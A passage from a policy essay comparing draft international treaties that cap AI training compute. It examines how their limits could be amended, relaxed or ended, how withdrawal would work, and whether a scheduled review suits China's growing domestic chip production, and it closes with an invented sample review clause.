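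The draft does better on who would measure progress. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models that developers have trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need revision. Its own officials would run the tests, and other governments would not normally get access to the models. However, Article X requires the body to give the US and Chinese governments all the information it receives or generates, so each might learn how efficient the other's training methods are.

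MIRI's draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including research on better training algorithms, to slow the technical progress that makes its thresholds outdated. Inspectors would check that every run above 10²² FLOP uses only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they argue that without the ban even ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The ban would be hard to verify, since a few people with common hardware could work on a new method in secret. But if it worked even partly, the parties would need to change the thresholds much less often.

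Miotti's treaty provides no immediate way to lower its compute cap, although Article III states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and *Taking control* (2023), a related set of policy proposals, also calls for yearly meetings. But the treaty has no rule for adopting a new cap at its own meetings, and leaves that to an international agency that the parties only promise to negotiate. Since the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, the cap could bind its members for years before anyone had the power to lower it.

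The unit used to measure compute can also become outdated. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers, and it is unclear how the treaty would count those. MIRI's draft counts operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in the format the developer used, then takes the higher figure. If inspectors convert in proportion to the length of the numbers, a run of 10²⁴ operations on 32-bit numbers would be exactly at Miotti's limit but twice MIRI's.

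### Who could rewrite the agreement

MIRI's Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend any part of the agreement by consensus. The Council would send each proposal to all parties with an explanation. Parties could suggest amendments but would have no vote. MIRI's amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed, whereas a Montreal Protocol amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The article is in effect an adjustment procedure for the whole text, controlled by two governments.

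This would be quick, but other states might hesitate to join on those terms. The Netherlands, for example, would be putting the chip-machine maker ASML under rules that the United States and China could rewrite without Dutch involvement. It might ask for a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may come to include states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. This is one of the few parts of the draft that could respond to a power shift, but the draft sets no test for when a state qualifies, and the existing members would decide whom to admit.

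Review conferences would take place every three years and be open to every party, though the commentary says they may need to be more frequent.

Miotti's treaty has no amendment clause, so the general law of treaties would apply. Under that law, an amendment does not bind a party that doesn't accept it, so a state that rejected a lower cap could keep the old one and stay in the treaty.

### When the limits could end

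MIRI's draft has unlimited duration, though Scher and colleagues want it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. In the discussion that precedes the draft, they suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions: several years of success in making AI systems behave as intended, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Article XV, which sets the duration, does not mention these conditions. The superpowers would have to agree that the danger had passed and then amend the text.

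In Miotti's treaty, the future agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The treaty does not define such evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, in which developers above a compute threshold would face close oversight and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that posed unacceptable risks. Because the restriction would depend on evidence about safety, the parties would have less need for a separate rule on when it ends.

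Finke gives the most systematic account of how limits change or end. He calls a condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and one for permanently ending the agreement a termination condition. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly provide for states that want to leave before then.

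He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: the condition should show whether the parties have really dealt with the risks, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the parties have met the condition.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state that changes its mind should have a plausible way out.
- Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

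He then grades seven kinds of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
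| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition to be specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. Some of the grades look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, yet he notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

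Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking affects which option comes first. If we score low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, and weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, followed by the absence of incidents with 21, while a fixed time limit gets 19. With equal weights, the fixed time limit comes first. Finke puts accuracy first partly because he assumes that governments take the risks from AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably prefer a fixed time limit.

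Nobody knows how to write the highest-scoring condition. One option is to ask a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough, but governments may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts and resent being overruled. Another is to list technical goals, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, or a system that withstands a fixed amount of expert effort to make it produce harmful output. Finke thinks none of these would be enough alone.

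Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because the organisation might otherwise impose ones that are too strict or too lax. But this wouldn't protect a cautious state for long, because a government that wants no limits could end the cap by rejecting every condition and refusing to extend the agreement. Finke suggests that approval by some of the signatories might be enough, which would weaken this veto if they could also vote to extend.

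His proposal also does little about drift, since he discusses raising the limit but has no procedure for lowering it. At threefold progress a year, an unchanged cap would be 243 times looser after five years and almost 2,200 times looser after seven. He does note that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing to expand, so the parties might have to tighten it then.

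### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke bases his notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to hold them. The signatories need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that such a run takes about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a leading model today. According to the Epoch AI figures he uses, the fastest builder so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. He chooses the shorter time, so that a state that gives notice when construction begins is free of the cap when the rival's data centre opens. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

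The calculation leaves no time for noticing the construction. Suppose that the signatories discover it after two months and give notice at once.

| Rival's building time | Rival can start training | Signatory can start, 4 months' notice | Signatory can start, 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 14 |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 6 | Month 14 |

Four months' notice leaves the signatories two months behind the fastest builder, and twelve months' notice leaves them ten months behind. Ten months is longer than the lead of about seven months that Finke reports for American models over Chinese ones. Against the 12-month plan, the longer notice leaves them only two months behind. Satellite monitoring of building sites could shorten these delays, as could a rule that lets all members exceed the cap once an outsider has.

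Finke's derivation also depends on a high cap. According to MIRI's table, an outsider could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with only about 1,000 H100s running for 12 days. Those chips draw less than a megawatt, so their owner could install them in an existing building. No realistic notice period would give the signatories a head start over that outsider.

MIRI's 12-month notice period instead gives inspectors time to deal with the departing state's chips. The period can be this long because members don't need a quick exit to protect themselves. They would try to stop a state outside the agreement rather than race it, beginning with sanctions and if necessary moving on to sabotage or military strikes, which Article XII calls Protective Actions.

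Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor precedent for his argument because any party could end it by giving two years' notice, as Japan did. Without a withdrawal clause, a dissatisfied superpower would also have no lawful way to leave unless the others consented.

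### What a departing state would give up

During the 12-month withdrawal period in MIRI's agreement, a departing state would have to help inspectors make sure it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to remove from its territory, or make permanently unusable, every cluster larger than 16 H100s and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still take Protective Actions against it if credible evidence showed it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they readily found in past treaties, and that they included them because one country's departure could lead others to follow.

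Without such a rule, the end of the notice period would be dangerous. By MIRI's figures, a state with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days, so its partner would have almost no warning beyond the notice itself.

A duty to surrender data centres and chipmaking machines before leaving would also change what a rising state gains by making its own chips. In the six-year example, the rising state leaves an agreement with fixed terms in year 4, when it would get 40 a year outside and 35 inside. Under the duty, it might get less by leaving than the 20 it could have had outside at signature. In that case it would never leave lawfully, however strong its chip industry became. The duty would also deter the leading state, which has more clusters to lose, from leaving early.

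But a state determined to leave would probably not dismantle its AI industry first. It would refuse, keep the chips and accept the consequences, so the clause could turn withdrawals into open defections. Protective Actions are meant to prevent this, but neither superpower seems at all likely to bomb the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. On Meyer's account, a rising state would also want a lot in return for agreeing to the dismantling duty when it signed.

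Another problem arises when a member of the Executive Council leaves the treaty. The departing state must move its clusters to places that the Council approves by consensus. If China gave notice, it would apparently keep its seat for the next 12 months and could reject every destination. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It avoids this by having the treaty's international agency approve the destinations.

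Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that would permanently shut down the chips in each other's data centres, or keep important AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize it. New chips could also need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Belfield describes a similar mechanism that slows or stops a chip that has no signed certificate. These measures would not need the cooperation of a state that had decided to leave, as long as its data centres depended on chips with such locks. A rising state that made its own chips would therefore have to agree to build the locks into them.

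### Whether any draft responds to falling chip dependence

MIRI's draft addresses chip production directly, as a danger to contain. Article VI presumes that members may buy chips from one another, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which must consider the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because its effects last longer, and they would be especially concerned if a country joined, built up a supply chain and then left. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no member could stockpile them for a quick start after withdrawal.

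These rules would slow a power shift, and inspectors would track the rising state's domestically made chips as well as its imports. But the rules give that state nothing in return for its growing strength. The United States could veto equipment sales to China indefinitely. China could keep developing its own machines, because the consensus rule covers only transfers, and could veto any limit on production. An appendix that imagines how negotiations might unfold includes adapting the agreement to a "changing geopolitical environment", but it contains no procedure for doing so.

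Finke focuses on a power shift from outside the agreement. He suggests that a signatory might claim a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories, which he calls one likely scenario. The claim might fail because the drafters would have foreseen such an event when they set the notice period. Finke recognises that what the signatories want will depend on how far the leading state is ahead of the next. But he assumes that the current gap will persist, and his conditions for relaxing the cap concern only safety.

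Chip dependence matters most to Belfield's proposal, because access to chips is the main reason for a state to accept the safeguards. Belfield argues that a state cannot escape this dependence by stockpiling, since chips become outdated within a few years or even months. He expects supply to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future because many steps in making the chips depend on a single company. By comparison, every good that nuclear suppliers control has at least six manufacturers. He acknowledges that export restrictions encourage other countries to build their own supply chains, but in 2024 he thought they were years or even decades from succeeding.

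None of the four proposals obliges the parties to reopen their terms when a state becomes less dependent on others for chips, though other drafts may. Under Belfield's agreement, members could reconsider their decision to cut off a state if it began to comply with the safeguards. A state that could make its own advanced chips would have much less reason to comply, and the agreement has no scheduled talks at which members could offer it something else in return.

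## Whether scheduled renegotiation suits falling chip dependence

The argument for writing a review into a compute agreement between the United States and China has four premises:

1. China's dependence on foreign chips will fall, and both governments can roughly foresee how fast.
2. As its dependence falls, China will want new terms and will be able to leave if it does not get them.
3. A review agreed at signature makes defection less likely than silence on the subject would.
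4. The review costs the parties less than it saves them.

Each premise is open to doubt. For instance, if China needed foreign chips for another 15 years, the parties could leave the question to a later government.

### How fast China's chip output is growing

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and most forecasts concern its Ascend line. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips, which are several times faster. Epoch also gives these totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic on paper. Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would make just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

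Memory holds Huawei back more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Since December 2024 the United States has restricted its sale to China. Epoch AI estimated which memory Huawei would use in 2026:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
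| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from Chinese makers | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile will probably run out this year. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei could therefore fall further behind Nvidia while China's own chip industry grows quickly.

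Chinese HBM may arrive even more slowly than that. In late October CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start limited production of an advanced type although only 20 to 30 per cent of the chips were usable, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, about 70 per cent are usable. A month later Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. This is hard to reconcile with 240,000 Ascend chips using Chinese HBM in 2026, though Huawei does not disclose who makes the HBM it designs.

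Chipmaking tools are the slowest part to replace. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, away from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to stay about half as dense as TSMC's until at least 2030, and Chinese replacements for the machines to arrive after that. Huawei plans to compensate for the lower density by stacking layers of circuitry, and its first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. China can still import most of the tools for bonding two layers, but it will have more trouble with three.

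In an earlier forecast, *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire similarly estimated that Huawei's output would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire, who wants to keep the export controls, used assumptions that he considered very favourable to Huawei, including that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware, so his assumption was about right and most analysts had underestimated Huawei's volume by half. His percentages look sound so far because Nvidia's lead is so large.

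There is also evidence for a faster catch-up. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else, so better memory supply would quickly raise Huawei's output. CXMT runs three factories of about 100,000 wafers a month each and could double that total with those it is building or planning. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least twelve times its 2028 figure. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) raises the possibility that SMIC doubles its capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to offset its older manufacturing process.

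Huawei's schedule has also moved. McGuire and IFP, a Washington think tank, both expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of the chip expected to do so, the Ascend 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, points out that the company admitted it could not meet demand, so the launch date is a poor guide to how many chips will follow.

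Export controls may have hastened China's switch to its own chips. After Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials pushed companies towards domestic suppliers. By the time the United States allowed sales of the H200, many buyers had switched, and shipments to China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. The stacking technique is another response to the controls. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that Huawei has already used it in a mass-produced phone chip.

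The export controls have probably sped up the switch to Chinese chips but slowed those chips' improvement, because they gave Huawei customers while keeping the best chipmaking machines from its suppliers. We cannot observe how Huawei would have done without them. Epoch AI says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

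How dependent China looks also varies with what it needs the chips for. The think tank CSIS argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the leading American training runs. It put that number at about 100,000. Huawei's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would equal roughly 120,000 H100s. If Epoch's estimate is right and Huawei could put them all in one place with working software, China would be close to independence by this standard while still producing under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

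Both governments can foresee the next two years fairly well. China will make many more chips, mostly for its own market, and will remain far behind in total. After 2028 the forecasts depend on memory factories that have not been built, and the highest plausible figure for Huawei's output in 2030 is about ten times the lowest. A review date in 2030 or 2031 is a reasonable guess, but relying on the date alone would be risky because the forecast behind it could easily be wrong by several years.

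### Whether fear could hold China in

The theory and the investment-treaty evidence both suggest that a state that has gained power wants new terms. Xu made a similar point about chips when he told reporters that Chinese people will not accept outsiders deciding which products they can have. He runs a company that profits from this view, but Beijing's purchasing policy is consistent with it.

Leaving a compute agreement would still hurt China at first. The Institute for Progress (IFP) forecasts that the computing power available to China will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65 per cent would come from American-designed chips, and Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents from foreign data centres. If China left, the United States could try to cut off the rented part,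 almost a third of the total, within days. It could not recall chips already in Chinese data centres, and those chips would run for years. The forecast came before the tighter American rules on overseas data centres, which may already have reduced the rented share.

The main objection to the second premise is that China might stay in the agreement for reasons other than chips. Its leaders may fear what unrestricted AI development would do to everyone. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that states cannot gain lasting security by racing without safeguards, because rivals copy advances within months and every state then faces the same dangers. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A government that accepted his argument would want to keep a cap even if it made all its own chips.

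China may also fear that the United States would race ahead without an agreement. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI, according to the Institute for Progress, and an equal cap prevents it from using that advantage in a single training run. If China left, it would lose that protection, and American companies could train models on a scale that Chinese companies could not match. The threat is limited, however, because the institute's analysts think the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months, partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of larger models.

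Fear of an American race or of AI itself lowers the value of leaving, so by the interval rule the agreed terms last longer. They last indefinitely only if the fear grows as fast as the rising state's chip industry. Fear of an American race will probably shrink instead, because a cap protects China less as China's own computing power grows. Fear of AI itself could well grow if accidents become more serious, but nobody can schedule that increase in advance.

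Fear also does little to settle how the parties divide the benefits. If both governments dread a collapse, each may expect the other to give way on chip prices, and they could end the agreement even though neither wants to. Fear of a rival's progress is also a reason to cheat in secret, because a hidden model would protect against the other side's hidden model. The second premise is therefore too strong. China will probably want new terms once it needs fewer foreign chips, but for several years it would have good reasons not to leave the agreement openly over them.

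### A known date compared with silence

A review date could do more to discourage secret training than any other kind of defection. In the six-year example, suppose the rising state could secretly train a model above the cap in year 2. Inspectors would have a 50% chance of catching it, and the agreement would end if they did.

Without a renegotiation clause or any hope of a better offer, the rising state risks nothing by cheating, because from year 3 it would get at least as much outside the agreement as inside. It therefore cheats even if the secret model is worth very little. If a review in year 3 will instead bring an equal split, staying is worth 15 more than leaving in year 3, 10 more in year 4 and 5 more in year 5, a total of 30. An even chance of losing that 30 is an expected loss of 15, so the rising state cheats only if the model is worth more than 15.

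The rising state might expect a fair offer even without a clause. If it believed the leading state would propose an equal split in year 4, it would lose 10 + 5 = 15 if caught, and its expected loss from cheating would be 7.5. In this example the scheduled date doubles the deterrent. If the rising state thought the scheduled talks had only an even chance of success, the date would deter it no more than a confident expectation of an offer in year 4.

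This deterrent wears off by year 5, when the rising state has no further review to look forward to and loses nothing if it is caught. Reviews have to recur so that a state disappointed by one still has a reason to keep a clean record for the next.

A government that asks for unscheduled talks also signals that it is unhappy, and the other government may respond by tightening export controls before the talks begin. A scheduled review does not send that signal. The historical cases are mixed, so the third premise rests mostly on theory. It also assumes that the rising state expects something from the review.

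### What a review would cost

A review date that everyone knows years ahead could lead China to stockpile before the talks begin, and the leading state could spend money to prevent it. Chinese firms had advance warning of the American controls on HBM, and in the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect, they bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

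Suppose that each state spends 12 on improving its position before the review, as in the earlier illustration, for a total of 24. In the six-year example, a timely new deal is worth 60 more to the two states together than an exit in year 4. The clause is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a timely deal by at least 24 ÷ 60, or 40 percentage points, which seems a lot to expect. But if the states would have done three-quarters of the spending anyway, the clause adds only 6 to the total and has to raise the chance by 10 points.

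The second figure is probably closer to the truth. China already has many reasons to build chip and memory factories, and a review would add little to those reasons. Physical limits would also constrain a sprint. In an Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply to it, at a cost of over $40 billion, but its output is still only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The parties can further reduce the reward for sprinting by counting home-made chips towards the agreement's limits and basing allocations on a past year.

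Persuading the leading state to sign may be harder. An American official who believes the forecasts of a widening gap will ask why the United States should promise to reopen terms that favour it. McGuire argues similarly that Huawei's weakness shows the export controls are working. A Chinese official who believes Huawei's schedule will see the review as the most valuable part of the agreement.

Disagreement about how fast China's chip output will grow can help the negotiators. Suppose the parties agree that China will get an extra 15 a year once its output passes a stated level. If the American side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this within the period, it expects to give up 1.5 a year. If the Chinese side puts the chance at 70 per cent, it expects to receive 10.5. The United States can then obtain stricter inspections in return for a promise that it thinks it probably won't have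 to keep. But China knows more about its own factories, so American negotiators should treat its eagerness for the deal as a possible sign that their estimate is too low.

The remaining drawback is that a review could lead the parties to bargain over the safety limits. China might refuse to renew the cap until chips became cheaper, or American companies might press their government to accept a higher cap in exchange for smaller concessions on chips. The parties can keep the cap off the agenda so that a failed review does not by itself end it, but a state that can leave the whole agreement can still threaten the cap indirectly.

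The fourth premise seems right for an agreement whose review covers only the terms that depend on chip supply, but it is doubtful for one whose review reopens everything.

### A date, a measured trigger or both

A fixed date is simple and hard to dispute, but it can be badly timed, as the range of forecasts for 2030 suggests. The alternative is to open a review when some measured quantity crosses a threshold. An obvious choice is the share of new AI chips in China that Chinese companies make, with a review at 50 per cent.

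Analysts already disagree about Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese chips out of about 4 million in 2025, or 41 per cent, with Nvidia at 55 per cent. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had only 40 per cent in 2025 and would fall to 8 per cent in 2026, according to MarketScale. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the high-end market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. On some of these counts, a 50 per cent trigger would have opened a review this year, although most of the computing power available to China comes from American-designed chips.

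The definition of a Chinese chip matters as much. All of Huawei's estimated 1.5 million chips in 2026 are Chinese designs, but only about two-thirds (990,000) could do without foreign memory, and 16 per cent use Chinese HBM. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If the trigger is meant to measure what the leading state could withhold, a chip with foreign parts that Huawei cannot replace should not count as domestic.

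Either state could also manipulate the domestic share. Suppose that China adds a million H100-equivalents in a year, 400,000 domestic and 600,000 imported, so that the domestic share is 40 per cent. If Beijing blocks half the imports, the share rises to 57 per cent without any extra Chinese production. If Washington instead licenses another 400,000 imports, the share falls to 29 per cent. Shifts of this size are realistic. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home in a year until 2028 or 2029. A change in American rules can also move the figures suddenly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a recent change shrank the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

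A better trigger compares domestic output with a number the treaty fixes, such as the yearly chip allocation the leading state has promised. Neither buying fewer foreign chips nor selling more would then affect the trigger.

Someone still has to measure the output. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. If estimates of yearly output were equally uncertain and output doubled every year, the parties could disagree by about 17 months over when it crossed the threshold. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

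Inspectors working under an agreement could do much better than outside analysts. A state that wanted an early review would have to show them real chips, and they could open a sample. If a tenth of the chips declared as domestic contained forbidden foreign parts, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only about once in 200 tries. If one chip in 50 were falsely declared, the sample would miss them all more than a third of the time, but so few false declarations would hardly affect the trigger. A state could still hide output to avoid a review, though a rising state would usually want one.

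Using both a fixed date and a trigger addresses most of these problems. The trigger can only bring a review forward, so a dispute over measurement can't delay the talks past the fixed date.

### A sample clause

The following invented clause would suit an agreement that entered into force on 1 January 2028.

> 1. The Parties shall open a review on 1 January 2031 and every three years after that.
> 2. The Parties shall also open a review within 90 days of the Inspectorate certifying that, over four consecutive quarters, a receiving Party made AI chips without any part listed in Annex B, and that those chips had at least half the computing capacity of its yearly allocation under Article 4. If a Party has refused access, the Inspectorate shall decide the point against that Party. Only one early review may take place between scheduled reviews.
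> 3. The review shall cover chip allocations, licence fees, the sharing of inspection costs, and inspection methods. It shall not cover the training cap, the chip register or the right to inspect, which the Parties may change only under Article 7.
> 4. A review may last no longer than nine months. During a review, neither Party may give notice of withdrawal or tighten export controls on Annex B items.
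> 5. If the review ends without agreement, the licence fees and cost shares in Annex D shall apply until the next review. All other terms shall continue.

The first date comes after the period that analysts can forecast with some confidence, and soon after Huawei's first stacked Ascend chips are due. If the yearly allocation is three million H100-equivalents, the trigger is 1.5 million. On Epoch AI's median forecast, Huawei alone would reach about a million in 2028, still below the trigger. In the optimistic case, Huawei would be far above the trigger in 2030, and the early review would probably come in 2029 or 2030. If Chinese HBM continued to disappoint, the talks would still open in 2031.

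Setting the threshold at half the allocation is arbitrary. A lower threshold would lead to more frequent talks than the leading state wanted, while one near the full allocation would trigger the review only when the rising state could already leave and lose little. Technical experts would also need to revise the Annex B list regularly, because a part that nobody in China can make today may be commonplace in three years.

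Inspection methods belong on the agenda because the technology for checking chips will still be developing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips. Tamper-resistant counters that record how much training a chip has done are among the most useful for a treaty and the least mature. By one estimate, they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. If work began when the agreement entered into force, they would become common sometime between mid-2033 and the start of 2036. Ansari warns that control of chipmaking may by then be too dispersed for anyone to impose them. At the 2031 review, China could agree to put such counters in its own chips in return for better supply terms, while it still wanted foreign supply.

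The cap stays off the agenda for the reasons given above. Article 7 would set out a separate procedure for adjusting the cap, with scheduled cuts that take effect by default.

Paragraph 5 needs the most care. The table shows what each state collects over the example's six years under each default outcome if the year 3 talks fail. In the third row, Annex D gives the rising state 42.5 a year from year 3, halfway between its old payoff and an equal split, and the leading state 57.5.

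| Outcome of the year 3 talks | Leading state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, and everything lapses | 285 | 225 |
| Failure, and the old terms continue | 315 | 225 |
| Failure, and Annex D applies | 335 | 235 |
| Success, with an equal split | 345 | 255 |

With Annex D, both states do better after failed talks than they would under either of the other defaults, because the rising state stays in the agreement until year 5. Both still prefer a successful review. The leading state also knows when it signs the most it can lose from a failed review before the next one, which may make it more willing to agree.

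The fallback must not be too generous. If Annex D gave the rising state 46 a year, it would stay through year 5 and the leading state would collect 357. That is more than the leading state gets from an equal split, so it would have a reason to let the talks fail. Negotiators can't calculate payoffs this precisely, so they should aim for a fallback that both sides would find slightly disappointing. They should also expect to misjudge it, which is another reason to hold the next review within three years.

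The parties could make any review matter less by adopting reciprocal caps, which bind both states equally however many chips either makes, or by sharing the benefits of advanced AI with whichever state falls behind.
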